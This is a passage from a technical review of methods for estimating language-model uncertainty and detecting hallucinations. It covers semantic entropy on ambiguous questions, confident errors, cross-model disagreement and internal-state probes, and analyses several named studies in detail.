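Tomov and colleagues also explain mathematically why the methods work on TriviaQA. When only one answer is correct, the divergence is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. High entropy means that no answer has a high probability, including the correct one. In the earlier run where the model scattered its answers over four actors, the entropy was 1.28. With four possible answers, a model with that entropy can't give any of them more than 46%, so its divergence is at least 0.77, whichever actor is correct.

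Low entropy is weaker evidence of knowledge, because a model can be confident in a false answer. But such errors add heavily to a model's average loss, so a model with a low average loss can't make many of them. Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.3 and puts at least 90% probability on a single answer for 80% of the questions. Each time that answer is wrong, the loss is at least −ln 0.1 = 2.30. Even if these errors made up all of the loss, they could occur on at most 0.3 / 2.30 = 13% of all questions, or 16% of the confident answers. At least 84% of the confident answers must therefore be correct. With an average loss of 1.5, the same calculation guarantees only that at least 19% are correct.

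Both arguments fail when a question can have several valid answers. Suppose a model splits its answers evenly between "Royalists" and "Parliamentarians". If the question asks which side Oliver Cromwell fought on, one answer has a true probability of 1 and the divergence is ln 2 = 0.69. If the question asks for either of the two main factions in the English Civil War, and the true probabilities are 50/50, the divergence is zero. The prediction is the same in both cases, so any score calculated from it alone is too.

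The general proof has the same form. For any prediction, the true distribution could match it exactly, making the divergence zero. It could also put all the probability on the answer the model gives the lowest probability, making the divergence at least ln K when there are K possible answers. No formula that uses only the prediction can distinguish these two cases.

Comparing several models doesn't solve the problem. If three models each give all their probability to a different component of the fire triangle, their disagreement score reaches its maximum of 1.10. Yet their averaged prediction gives each component a probability of one third, which differs from the Wikipedia distribution by only 0.006.

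The proof doesn't rule out scores that use more than the prediction. For example, a score could use the question's wording, since the words "name one" suggest that there are several answers. The proof covers every conceivable truth, however unlikely, so it can't show how badly a score will do on a particular set of questions. That depends on how often the model's spread of answers comes from ignorance and how often it comes from real variety.

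### How close to random are the scores?

Tomov and colleagues describe performance on ambiguous questions as close to random in their abstract, and later write that no method significantly beats a random baseline. The later claim doesn't fit their table. Semantic entropy reached a concordance of 0.67 on AmbigQA. With 2,553 questions, the concordance of a score unrelated to divergence would have a standard deviation of roughly 0.007, so chance can't explain that result. On MAQA, which has 468 questions, the standard deviation is about 0.015, so a concordance of 0.52 is consistent with guessing but 0.59 isn't.

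Results on AmbigQA were better still when the researchers divided questions into high and low divergence. With the boundary at ln 1.5, semantic entropy for Gemma 3 12B had an AUROC of 0.78 on AmbigQA, compared with 0.95 on TriviaQA and 0.54 on MAQA. The researchers attribute the AmbigQA figure largely to questions where one answer dominates the reference distribution. This explanation is reasonable and suggests that performance falls gradually as the variety of valid answers grows.

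Performance also depends on how much the model knows. The researchers ran semantic entropy on four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters.

| Gemma 3 size | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 4 billion | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 12 billion | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| 27 billion | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

The smallest model has often learned none of the valid answers and its answers vary widely, so high entropy still coincides with a lack of knowledge. The largest has usually learned several, so more of its entropy reflects the variety of valid answers. If the trend holds beyond one family of models, semantic entropy will be least informative about divergence in the models with the most knowledge.

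The models' internal states seem to contain some signal beyond what is already in the predictions, although Tomov and colleagues also conclude that they do not. In their results on MAQA, the linear probe beat semantic entropy for all six models. In separating high from low divergence at a boundary of ln 2, the probe for Gemma 3 12B had an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.56 for semantic entropy. Although the comparison favours the probe, which learns from reference probabilities that semantic entropy never uses, it shows that the internal states contain some usable information.

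### Text counts as truth

All these results depend on Wikipedia counts being a good substitute for the true probabilities. The argument for using them is that a model trained on unlimited text would reproduce the frequencies in that text, so any difference between a real model's probabilities and those frequencies reflects something the model has yet to learn. Tomov and colleagues concede that nobody has shown that language models approach these frequencies.

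The counts are fairly stable, as probabilities estimated from two other large collections of text were mostly similar. Across the three sources, the concordance of semantic entropy for Gemma 3 12B ranged from 0.53 to 0.55 on MAQA and from 0.60 to 0.66 on AmbigQA. Allowing for random error in the counts made the uncertainty scores look worse. But these checks can't show that text frequency is the right standard.

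On the Frozen question, a model that always answers "Elsa" is never wrong, but its divergence would be infinite, like that of the earlier model that always named Holloway. To avoid this, the researchers assign a probability of 0.01 to any valid answer missing from the samples. The divergence is then 0.67 ln(0.67/1) + 0.33 ln(0.33/0.01) = 0.89. This is above ln 2, so their main classification test would count the model as highly uncertain about a question it always answers correctly. The problem matters most for the instruction-tuned models, which had an entropy of zero on most questions. Much of their measured divergence may come from the models failing to vary their answers.

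Text frequency is even harder to defend when a question is unclear. Nahum and colleagues give the example "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?" Most users probably mean the US bill, but Canada and Australia also have ten-dollar notes. The number of passages about each note doesn't measure how many users mean that one.

Preparing the data also changed the questions. An AmbigQA question that now asks for "one princess in Frozen" is clear and has two correct answers. The AmbigQA results are therefore better evidence about questions with several valid answers than about unclear questions. The researchers also dropped every question for which any valid answer lacked a confirmed passage. Models are probably least likely to know facts that Wikipedia rarely states, so this would remove many of the questions they know least about.

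### Matched questions of three kinds

The dataset from Goloburda and colleagues separates the two kinds of ambiguity and marks answers as right or wrong, so it avoids text counts. It has 539 sets of three matched questions, built from 592 questions in MAQA.

For the version with one answer, the researchers picked a valid answer at random and had GPT-5 add a clue that ruled out the others. Graduate students checked each result with a web search, accepting 497, editing 67 and rejecting 28. The version with several answers asks for any item on the original list, such as one of the two factions in the English Civil War. That version was the easiest to write, with 48 edits and one rejection.

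To make the unclear version, GPT-5 removed a necessary detail from the question with one answer. In an example from its instructions, a question about the first club to win the European Cup, the Cup Winners' Cup and the UEFA Cup becomes one about "all three of those tournaments". GPT-5 did this poorly, either leaving only "Who did that?" or keeping so much detail that the question was still clear. The students edited 218 of these questions and rejected 26. If the students rejected any version of a question, the researchers dropped the whole set of versions.

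The finished questions are well matched, but the unclear ones are slightly artificial. A phrase such as "those tournaments" shows that context is missing, whereas an ambiguous question about when The Office ended looks complete. A model might therefore recognise the artificial questions as unclear more easily.

The table gives the prediction rejection ratio (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), averaged over the five models, for six of the 16 methods. The last column mixes the questions with one answer and their unclear versions.

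| Method | One answer | Several valid answers | One answer and unclear, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Number of distinct meanings among samples | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Semantic density, the share of probability on meanings close to the main answer | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 |
| CoCoA, which multiplies token entropy by disagreement among samples | 0.605 | 0.413 | 0.453 |
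| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

Goloburda and colleagues trace the two falls to opposite errors. When a question has several valid answers, correct responses get uncertainty scores that are too high. If a model divides its probability evenly among four correct actors, each name has a probability of 0.25 and an uncertainty score of −ln 0.25 = 1.39, the same as if the model were guessing among four suspects. Methods based on agreement also score such responses too high, as semantic entropy did with the earlier question about any cast member.

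When a question is unclear, uncertainty scores tend to be too low because the model picks one meaning and answers it consistently. In the researchers' score distributions for Gemma 3 12B, answers to unclear questions have lower uncertainty than wrong answers to clear ones. When a question has several valid answers, the scores are too high. No single adjustment can correct both errors, because raising every score would make the second one worse.

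The averages hide large differences between models. The next table gives the rejection ratio for semantic entropy and the share of answers marked correct.

| Model | Ratio, one answer | Ratio, several answers | Correct, one answer | Correct, several answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.611 | 0.640 | 68.6% | 76.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.605 | 0.484 | 69.0% | 76.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.533 | 0.530 | 64.7% | 70.5% |
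| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.743 | 0.237 | 88.5% | 84.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.454 | 0.252 | 94.8% | 91.8% |

Having several valid answers made almost no difference to semantic entropy for Llama 8B and Qwen. The fall was largest for Llama 70B, which fits the trend Tomov and colleagues found in Gemma.

The lists of valid answers may have been incomplete, which could also explain the larger models' results. Questions that accept any of several answers should generally be easier than single-answer questions, and the three smaller models did get more of them right, but the two larger models got fewer right. The larger models might have given valid answers that weren't listed, which the grader was instructed to mark wrong. The human checkers were asked whether each question fitted its listed answers, but not to look for missing ones. GPT-4.1 had only 44 answers marked wrong among the questions with several valid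 answers, so a few marking errors could change its ratio considerably. The clue added to each single-answer question could also have helped the larger models more than the smaller ones.

The study by Tomov and colleagues also tested the three smaller models, in the same instruction-tuned versions. In that study, semantic entropy's concordance with divergence on MAQA was only 0.53 to 0.55. In the matched dataset, also drawn from MAQA, it predicted wrong answers with a ratio of 0.48 to 0.64. The prompts and the selection of questions differ, but the contrast is too large to ignore. A score can be nearly useless for ranking divergence and still help a user decide which answers to reject, as the example of the model that always answers "Elsa" shows.

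### What counts as a correct answer to an unclear question

In the matched dataset, the only correct response to an unclear question is to ask for clarification or decline to answer. Llama 8B did so only 19 times out of 539, Qwen four times, and the other three models never. But the prompt included instructions to answer in one sentence and "provide only the answer", which discourage asking for clarification. Goloburda and colleagues acknowledge that different prompting could raise the rate. They did not test models that reason at length before answering, and such models might notice the missing detail more often.

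As a result, almost every unclear question counts as an error, whatever the model answers. In the mixed test, GPT-4.1 is marked wrong on 28 clear questions and 539 unclear ones, so unclear questions make up 95% of its errors (75% for Llama 8B). The rejection ratio in this condition therefore mostly measures whether a score can distinguish unclear questions from clear ones that the model answered correctly. That ability is useful, but the ratio measures something different on questions with one answer, so part of the fall reflects the change of task.

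Low uncertainty about an unclear question isn't always a mistake either. Nahum and colleagues point out that the answer to "What is the tallest building in the world?" may be the same whether the user means the highest tip or the highest occupied floor. Someone who wants only the building's name can then rely on the answer without specifying the measure.

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* marks an answer to an AmbigQA question as correct if it matches any of the listed answers. Even under this more lenient rule, uncertainty scores predicted errors less well on ambiguous questions than on clear ones. The rejection ratio for semantic entropy was 0.68 on clear questions and 0.46 on ambiguous ones with Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.54 and 0.30 with Qwen3 14B. The strict definition of a correct response therefore can't be the only reason the scores do worse on ambiguous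 questions.

However, accepting any listed answer makes an unclear question work like one with several valid answers. A model whose answers vary between two acceptable meanings gets a high uncertainty score but is always marked right, which is the opposite of the error Goloburda and colleagues found. Neither marking rule fits a user who had one meaning in mind and needs to know whether the model answered that one.

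### Ambiguity as an extra input

A high uncertainty score may indicate either an error or a question with several answers, so one remedy is to tell the system which questions are ambiguous. However, uncertainty scores are poor at identifying these questions. For Llama 3.1 8B on AmbigQA, the same study found that six common scores each had an AUROC of 0.54 or 0.55 on this task. Simple classifiers using the model's internal states reached 0.71 to 0.73.

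A model's answers are a poor guide to whether a question is ambiguous. As in the earlier Jungle Book example, a model that knows only one film can make an unclear question look clear. Nahum and colleagues add that a clear question can look ambiguous if the model responds differently to two rewordings with the same meaning. They therefore have a model list possible clarifications, group those with the same meaning and calculate the entropy of the groups, without generating any answers. On three benchmarks, this raised the average AUROC for detecting ambiguity from 0.609 to 0.633, which is still weak. It also used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens.

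The error-prediction study trains its detector on questions already labelled as ambiguous or clear. It then trains two small networks to predict errors from uncertainty scores, one on each kind of question. If â is the detector's estimate of the chance that a question is ambiguous, the combined prediction is

(1 − â) × prediction for clear questions + â × prediction for ambiguous questions

A score of 1.28 can then count as strong evidence of an error when the question is probably clear, but weak evidence when it is probably ambiguous. A comparison version uses the true labels. The table gives rejection ratios on AmbigQA.

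| Model and scores used | No ambiguity signal | True label | Detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| Qwen3 14B, six scores combined | 0.555 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, six scores combined | 0.632 | 0.651 | 0.633 |
| A²Search 7B, a model trained to handle ambiguity, six scores combined | 0.543 | 0.573 | 0.580 |

The gains are real in most cases but often small. For Llama with all six scores, the detector adds 0.001. The researchers also chose their training settings using the same questions they report results on, which they warn may make the figures too optimistic.

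The detector's estimate sometimes helps more than the true label, which is odd. The researchers suggest that a probability contains more useful information than a yes-or-no label. The results for clear questions alone point to another reason. For Qwen3 with semantic entropy, the true label left the ratio on those questions at 0.538, as expected, because labeling every question as clear gives the system no reason to reorder them. The detector's estimate raised the ratio to 0.594, so it must carry information about errors beyond the human label of "ambiguous". The gain from the true label, which is between 0.02 and 0.05 in the four rows above, is therefore a better measure of the value of knowing about ambiguity.

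A third dataset in the study, of yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence, shows much larger gains. Using the true label raised Qwen3's ratio from 0.499 to 0.967. But both "yes" and "no" count as correct for the ambiguous questions, so every model got all of them right. Labelling a question as ambiguous therefore also reveals that the model's answer was marked correct.

These results give some support to the view that predicting correctness is a sufficient test. The researchers trained the system to predict errors, with ambiguity as an extra input, and needed neither true answer probabilities nor successful repairs. The results also support the main objection to that view, since the same uncertainty score was better evidence of an error on a clear question than on an ambiguous one. A proponent of reference distributions would expect this, but a yes-or-no label was enough to get the benefit.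 For the repair view, the study shows that the kind of question matters, but the system only learned to abstain more accurately. The researchers did not test whether its estimate of ambiguity could identify questions where clarification would correct the answer.

### What would settle the disagreement

Researchers could resolve part of the disagreement by regrading the existing answers. For the matched questions with several valid answers, they would need to add the correct answers that the larger models gave but the original lists left out. If semantic entropy then predicts errors by Llama 70B and GPT-4.1 about as well as it does on questions with one answer, incomplete lists caused most of the drop. If the ratios stay near 0.24, having several valid answers is a problem even for a user who only wants to know which answers to reject.

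The unclear questions need a third marking rule. Each copy of a question would have one intended meaning, and the share of copies with each meaning would match how often users intend it. An answer would count as correct only if it fits that copy's meaning. A model that always picks the less common meaning would then be wrong most of the time, so a low uncertainty score for its answers would be a clear failure.

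It would also help to calculate divergence and correctness from the same answers. Results based on Wikipedia counts could be disputed, but invented worlds like those of Dai and colleagues have exact probabilities. Each of their questions is about the chance of a single event, so researchers would have to add questions with several correct answers and control which of those answers each model had learned. If scores then tracked errors but not divergence, the collapse that Tomov and colleagues report would matter to researchers who want to measure a model's ignorance, but much less to users deciding which answers to trust. If scores tracked neither, users would need to know how many valid answers a question had before they could interpret its score.

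## Can confident errors be detected and sorted?

A model that wrongly answers "Mel Blanc" ten times out of ten has a semantic entropy of zero, the same as a model that repeats the right name. Detecting the error therefore requires a signal other than the spread of the answers, and correcting it also requires knowing whether the model lacks the fact or has it but fails to use it.

### Three meanings of "confident"

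Researchers call an error confident when the model's samples agree, when the model states a high probability for its answer, or when the wording contains no doubt. These measures can give different results. In the Jungle Book run with the missing fact, the model's answers were spread over four actors, which indicates uncertainty, but each was a bare name with no expression of doubt. If a model instead wrote "I'm not sure, but maybe Mel Blanc" ten times, its samples would agree while its wording expressed doubt. A model could also write "Mel Blanc" every time but put its confidence at 40% when asked for a percentage.

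Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, treat an answer as confident unless its wording explicitly expresses uncertainty. They found that the models' stated confidence percentages added little, because these were high for wrong answers and fell close to zero only when the models declined to answer.

Two papers that share an author, Yarin Gal, also define "confabulation" differently. Farquhar and colleagues use it for a wrong answer that changes from sample to sample, while Kim and colleagues use it for one that stays wrong however they reword the question. The scattered actors fit the first definition, and Blanc fits the second if no rewording corrects it. The papers therefore don't contradict each other when Farquhar and colleagues report that semantic entropy detects confabulations and Kim and colleagues report that detectors struggle with them.

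The meanings of "epistemic" and "aleatoric" have also shifted. Another 2026 paper calls errors "epistemic" when a model asserts them and "aleatoric" when it hedges. By the older definitions, both are epistemic if the question is clear and has one answer, because more knowledge would correct either. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) uses "aleatoric" for the spread of one model's own samples. Under that usage, the scattered guesses about the cast are aleatoric, even though a cast list would settle the answer.

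### Errors about facts the model knows

*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to separate errors a model makes when it lacks the necessary knowledge from errors it makes despite having it. Simhi and others at the Technion extended the work in two later studies.

The procedure starts by testing what the model knows. The prompt contains three solved questions and then the test question. The model answers six times, once by taking the most likely token at each step and five times by sampling at a temperature of 0.5. If all six answers match the reference, the researchers conclude that the model knows the fact. If none match, they conclude that it lacks the fact. They set aside questions where only some of the answers match.

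On TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B answered 66.0% of questions correctly all six times and 30.6% incorrectly all six times, which leaves only 3.4% with mixed results. The low temperature probably contributes to this by making the six answers nearly identical. A lucky guess could therefore repeat six times, and the model could miss a fact every time that it gives only under another wording. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama had no correct answer for 64.4% of questions. Min and colleagues drew the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA from the same source, so some of these failures may be answers to a different reading of the question.

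The researchers then take the questions a model knows the answers to and add text that may lead it into error. They also give the model one solved question instead of three. The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B then gave a wrong answer.

| Text added to the prompt | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to be factual and precise | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
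| A request for help in the voice of some character | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| A story, with typing errors, about two students who only need to pass a test | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |
| Three other questions with false answers | 10.6–18.3% | 15.7–23.5% |

Even the instruction to be factual produced errors. Under the neutral prompt, Llama correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but with the instruction it answered "Arctic fox". The smaller number of solved examples may account for part of the change.

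To check that the two kinds of error differ, Simhi and colleagues added a further instruction to be factual and precise whatever was wrong with the text. This corrected 9% to 51% of the errors a model made despite knowing the answer, compared with 0.8% to 3.2% of those it made when it did not know the answer. The selection of questions accounts for some of this large gap. The model had previously answered every question in the first group correctly six times out of six, so almost any change to the prompt might bring the right answer back. The instruction even corrected 17% to 34% of the errors that had followed a nearly identical instruction, so its meaning probably contributed little to the corrections.

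Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, tried a different check, called steering, which changes the model's internal states and leaves the prompt alone. They averaged the states behind correct answers and the states behind wrong ones. They then added the difference, multiplied by a constant α, while the model was answering:

new state = old state + α × (average for correct answers − average for wrong answers)

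Steering supplies no facts, so it should mainly help a model that already has them. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors made despite knowledge and 5% to 7% of other errors, which supports the distinction between the two. But steering should have corrected almost none of the other errors if the models lacked the facts, so the six-answer test probably labeled some known facts as missing.

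### How certain are these errors?

When a model makes an error despite knowing the answer, it may still show signs of uncertainty, such as a low token probability. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (February 2025), Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues looked for errors without such signs. *HACK* (October 2025) sorted errors into four kinds, based on whether the model had the relevant knowledge and whether it was certain.

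| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the knowledge | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| The model lacks the knowledge | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

Both studies measure certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next-best token's, and semantic entropy. The first measure can overstate certainty, because a model that splits its probability between George Sanders and some other George would still give "George" a high probability.

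Each measure needs a threshold above which an answer counts as certain. The researchers take equal numbers of wrong and correct answers and choose the threshold that minimises the total of wrong answers above it and correct answers below it. Using equal numbers is conservative, because errors are naturally rare and keeping the natural proportions would have lowered the threshold and counted more errors as certain.

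The February study used two prompts, the story about the students and a child's request for help with a school project. Between 10% and 40% of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer were above the threshold. *HACK* used 56 prompts meant to resemble ordinary requests, and the range was 9% to 43%. The results for Mistral depended heavily on the measure.

| Model and dataset | First-token probability | Gap to the next token | Semantic entropy |
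|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 17.6% | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Mistral 7B, Natural Questions | 39.6% | 42.1% | 20.0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, TriviaQA | 22.4% | 21.8% | 22.8% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, Natural Questions | 28.7% | 27.2% | 31.2% |

On Natural Questions, twice as many of the base model's errors counted as certain when certainty was measured by token probability as when it was measured by semantic entropy. For the instruction-tuned version, semantic entropy gave the highest figure. A percentage of "confident errors" therefore means little without the measure and threshold used to calculate it.

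Some of these errors are also less certain than the name suggests. For the base version of Mistral with the child's prompt, the threshold for token probability was 0.5, and about 20% of the errors were above it. The instruction-tuned version is more worrying, since about 20% of its errors had a probability of at least 0.9. Greater size didn't remove the problem, as Gemma 2 27B was about as certain of its errors as the 9B version.

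No certainty measure separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, so some errors will always score above the threshold. To show that these errors are more than noise, Simhi and colleagues checked whether the same questions produced high-certainty errors under both prompts. They divided the number of shared questions by the number that appeared in either set. For Llama on TriviaQA, with token probability as the measure, the overlap was 27%, compared with 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. If each prompt produced 100 high-certainty errors, about 43 would be common to both, compared with about seven by chance.

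Noise can't explain an overlap that large. But the overlap doesn't show that confident errors have a separate cause, because a wrong answer with a high probability under one prompt is likely to have a high probability under a similar prompt.

The range of 9% to 43% is the share of confident errors among errors about facts the model knows, not among all errors. If 10% of known answers go wrong under a new prompt and the model is certain in 30% of those cases, it makes an error with certainty on three of every hundred known facts. Neither study measured how often a model makes an error with certainty because it has learned something false. If the model believes that Blanc voiced the snake, for example, his name belongs in the grid under "uninformed guess".

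### Errors that survive rewording

Kim and colleagues include those errors. They first audited 91 papers from five major conferences, all with "hallucination" in the title. Only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. The team also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers. All but one said hallucination should be kept separate from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

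The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on short factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. For each question, the researchers had an AI system write 30 paraphrases, which they checked for changes of meaning and for hints. They combined these with three instructions that ask for a short answer and with five settings for how the model chooses its tokens. All the combinations together make 30 × 3 × 5 = 450 variations. If the model answers the original question correctly, there is no error to classify. Otherwise the question gets one of three labels:

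- **Semantic illusion:** at least one variation produces the correct answer.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no variation produces the correct answer, and at least one response expresses doubt.
- **Confabulation:** every response is wrong and none expresses doubt.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from a psychological experiment in which people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark tend to say two, even though they know that the ark was Noah's. A semantic illusion is a recovered error, and a confabulation is a persistent one. Labels based on about ten paraphrases mostly matched those based on all 30, with a kappa of roughly 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

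A second labelling scheme adds an instruction that invites the model to say "I don't know" if it is uncertain. The next table compares the two schemes. Its last six rows are averages over the seven methods, out of 14 in the study, that detect errors from some kind of uncertainty.

| | Persistent | Recovered | Expressed doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors, no invitation | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Share of errors, with invitation | 4% | 64% | 32% |
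| Missed by detectors, no invitation | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Missed by detectors, with invitation | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Average hallucination score, no invitation | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Average hallucination score, with invitation | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Corrected after detection, no invitation | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Corrected after detection, with invitation | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

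Kim and colleagues conclude that detectors mostly pick up expressed uncertainty and miss half of the persistent errors once a model is invited to admit ignorance. The table supports a narrower claim, that the invitation mainly splits the same errors into two groups and the detectors do worse on the smaller one, the persistent errors. The detectors saw only the original question under both labelling schemes, so the invitation changed the labels but not the detectors' inputs. Weighted by their shares, persistent errors and expressed doubt together have a miss rate of about 34% without the invitation and 33% with it.

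Most of the answers under "expressed doubt" therefore also contained no doubt when the detectors processed them. A question gets that label if the model admits to not knowing in response to even one variation. Without the invitation, only 2% of errors met this condition, so for about 30 of the 32 percentage points under the label, the model had asserted a wrong answer to the original question. The opposite mismatch can occur when a model first says that it doesn't know and then answers one paraphrase correctly, because the rules classify this as a semantic illusion, which counts as a confident error.

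On this reading, the result still shows that persistent errors, which the model doesn't retract even when invited to, are harder to detect than errors it does retract. Persistent errors are also rare, at 4% of all errors. The detectors miss 50.4% of them on average, though this rate varies widely across the seven methods, with a standard deviation of 33.5 points. Of all errors, the detectors miss roughly 35%, and persistent errors account for about 2 points of that total, compared with 23 for recovered errors.

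These figures come without a false-alarm rate, which is needed to judge how useful a detector is. A detector that flagged half of all answers at random would also miss 50% of persistent errors, while one that missed 50% but flagged only 1% of correct answers would be very useful.

The labels matter more for correcting errors. The uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the recovered errors they detected and at most 4% of the persistent ones. Of all 14 methods, only those that supply outside knowledge corrected a sizable share of the persistent errors they detected, about 20%. We would expect this result from a repair test if most persistent errors come from missing or false facts. The other 80% could have gone uncorrected because the methods supplied the wrong facts or because the model did not use the right ones.

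### Does one correct answer show knowledge?

The labels depend on the rule that a single correct response shows accessible knowledge. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of guessing a fact it doesn't know on each try. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40 in ten independent tries and 0.79 in 30. Out of 1,000 questions whose answers it doesn't know, the model would get about 50 right the first time. If the other 950 were each reworded ten times, about 380 would be labelled "semantic illusions", and with 30 rewordings about 750 would be.

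A model's answers to real rewordings aren't independent, because it tends to answer similar questions the same way. In the extreme case, it would repeat its first wrong guess every time and never recover by luck. With ten rewordings, the share of lucky recoveries at this guessing rate is therefore between zero and 40%. Varying the instructions and the sampling as well gives the model more chances to guess correctly.

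Kim and colleagues report that the median recovered question was answered correctly on 17% of its 30 paraphrases for Gemma and 13% for Llama, or about five and four correct answers. Guessing could explain these medians when there are few plausible answers, since guessing evenly among six candidates succeeds 17% of the time and among eight 12.5% of the time. A model that knows only that the snake's voice came from someone in the 1967 cast would be choosing among about that many candidates. A 5% guessing rate would rarely produce these medians, because 30 independent tries would yield four or more successes 6% of the time and five or more 2% of the time. Half of the recovered questions are at or below the median, where luck is a still better explanation.

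The researchers checked that the paraphrases don't make the correct answer more probable, which rules out leaked hints but not lucky guesses. Lucky guesses also undermine their claim that the rate of persistent errors is an upper bound on inaccessible knowledge. They reason that more paraphrases can only move questions out of the persistent group. But if some questions leave it through lucky guesses, there could be more inaccessible knowledge than the rate indicates.

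The Technion test has the opposite bias. A model that answers correctly 17% of the time would almost never get six independent answers right, so the researchers would almost never count the fact as known. The model would get all six wrong 33% of the time and go into the group that lacks knowledge. Kim and colleagues would probably call the same fact accessible. The two projects may therefore reach different conclusions about what a model knows, even with the same model and questions.

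As a control, before rewording the question, the evaluator could choose a few plausible wrong answers, such as Sanders and Cabot, and count how often each appears. If Holloway, Sanders and Cabot each appear five times in 30, the model is guessing. If Holloway appears five times and the others never do, the model probably has some knowledge of who voiced the snake. The evaluator could also resample each rewording that worked, since a lucky success would usually not recur.

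### Disagreement between models

Even if a model answers "Mel Blanc" every time, another model may give a different answer. Hamidieh and colleagues score this disagreement by sampling answers from the model under test and from several others of similar size, then measuring how similar the answers are in meaning.

own spread = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between its answers and the other models' answers

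disagreement = total uncertainty − own spread

As a simplified example, suppose similarity is 1 when two answers give the same name and 0 when they give different names. The model under test always answers Blanc, so its own spread is 0. Of four other models, two always answer Holloway, one always answers Sanders and one always answers Blanc. The average similarity with them is 0.25, so total uncertainty and disagreement are both 0.75, and the score flags an error that semantic entropy misses.

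The main experiments covered five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and ten tasks, including question answering, translation and summarisation. Among the 5% of answers where a model's own responses varied least, wrong answers had significantly higher disagreement than correct ones. This difference shrank as the model's responses became more varied, so measuring disagreement helps most where self-consistency is least informative.

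The AUROC results cover all answers, confident or not. To keep the number of answers equal, the researchers took two from each of five models to measure total uncertainty and ten from one model to measure the spread of its own answers. Using total uncertainty increased the average AUROC by 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, and by 0.13 on German-to-English translation. On SimpleQA, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is still close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

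The score can also flag correct answers as errors. If only the tested model knows about Holloway and the others each name someone else, its correct answer gets a disagreement of 1, the highest possible value. Across datasets, Hamidieh and colleagues found that disagreement predicted errors well where the models tended to get the same questions right, and poorly where each model succeeded on different ones. It also did poorly on summaries, which can be correct in many different ways.

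Errors that models share are the more serious limit. If all four of the other models also answer Blanc, disagreement is zero, the same score as for a correct answer on which all the models agree. Shared errors therefore lower AUROC, just as repeated falsehoods do for semantic entropy. The ensemble that Johnson and colleagues tested had the same weakness.

In the 2024 study, Simhi and colleagues compared the errors two models made on facts both knew. The overlap was between 0.1 and 0.36, so if each model made 100 such errors, both would miss between 18 and 53 of the same questions. Even on those questions, their wrong answers could differ. A second model should therefore catch many of the errors a model makes despite knowing the answer.

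Learned falsehoods are different because models trained on similar text can pick up the same ones. TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, was among the tasks where total uncertainty helped least. Accuracy on the 80% of answers with the lowest uncertainty scores fell from 75.0% with own spread to 73.0% with total uncertainty, while on HotpotQA it rose from 66.2% to 69.2%. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the small gains on TruthfulQA to questions with several acceptable answers. Shared misconceptions would also limit the gains, and the AUROC for the whole dataset can't distinguish between the two explanations.

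Disagreement between models doesn't sort errors by cause either. A model that reads the question properly will disagree with "Reitherman", the answer for Mowgli, just as it disagrees with "Blanc". The disagreement score is equally high in both cases, although the first error calls for a clearer prompt and the second for the correct fact. The score can also be zero when none of the models knows the answer. If all five spread their answers over the same four actors in the same proportions, each model's answers are as similar to the other models' answers as they are to one another. All of the uncertainty is then counted as spread within each model, which Hamidieh and colleagues call aleatoric.

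### Signals inside the model

If other models share the error, the remaining way to detect it without an outside source is to examine the model's internal states. In the most direct attempt to sort errors by cause, Simhi and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier on those states to separate correct answers, errors made despite knowledge and errors made without it. The classifier was right 60% to 70% of the time with the prompts that contained false answers and about 50% with the milder prompts, compared with 33% for guessing. It may have succeeded partly by recognising obscure topics, since the facts a model lacks are probably more obscure than the ones it has.

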